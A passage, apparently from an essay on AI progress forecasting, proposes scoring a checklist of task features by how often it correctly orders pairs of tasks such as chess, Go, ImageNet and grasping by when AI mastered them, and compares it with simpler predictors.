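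They could then count how often AI mastered the higher-scoring task in a pair first. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. A task that AI still can't do should stay in the count, because it has already taken longer than any task that AI mastered over the same period.

The table of six tasks illustrates the count, using crossing times rather than dates because the tasks started in different years. Only chess, Go, ImageNet and grasping have usable times. If AI has gone at least 20 years without crossing the human range in grasping, that task has taken longer than ImageNet but can't yet be compared with chess or Go, which leaves four pairs. Wei's features order ImageNet and grasping correctly, order both chess and Go incorrectly relative to ImageNet, and tie chess with Go. Counting the tie as half gives 1.5 out of 4, or 38%, which is worse than guessing. Four famous tasks are far too few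 to reject his claim, whereas 200 tasks would supply up to 19,900 pairs.

A checklist of task features should also predict better than two simpler measures, the length of the task and how well current AI already does it. If AI succeeds in 45% of its attempts at one task and none at another, most people would guess that it will master the first one sooner, without considering how easy the answers are to check.
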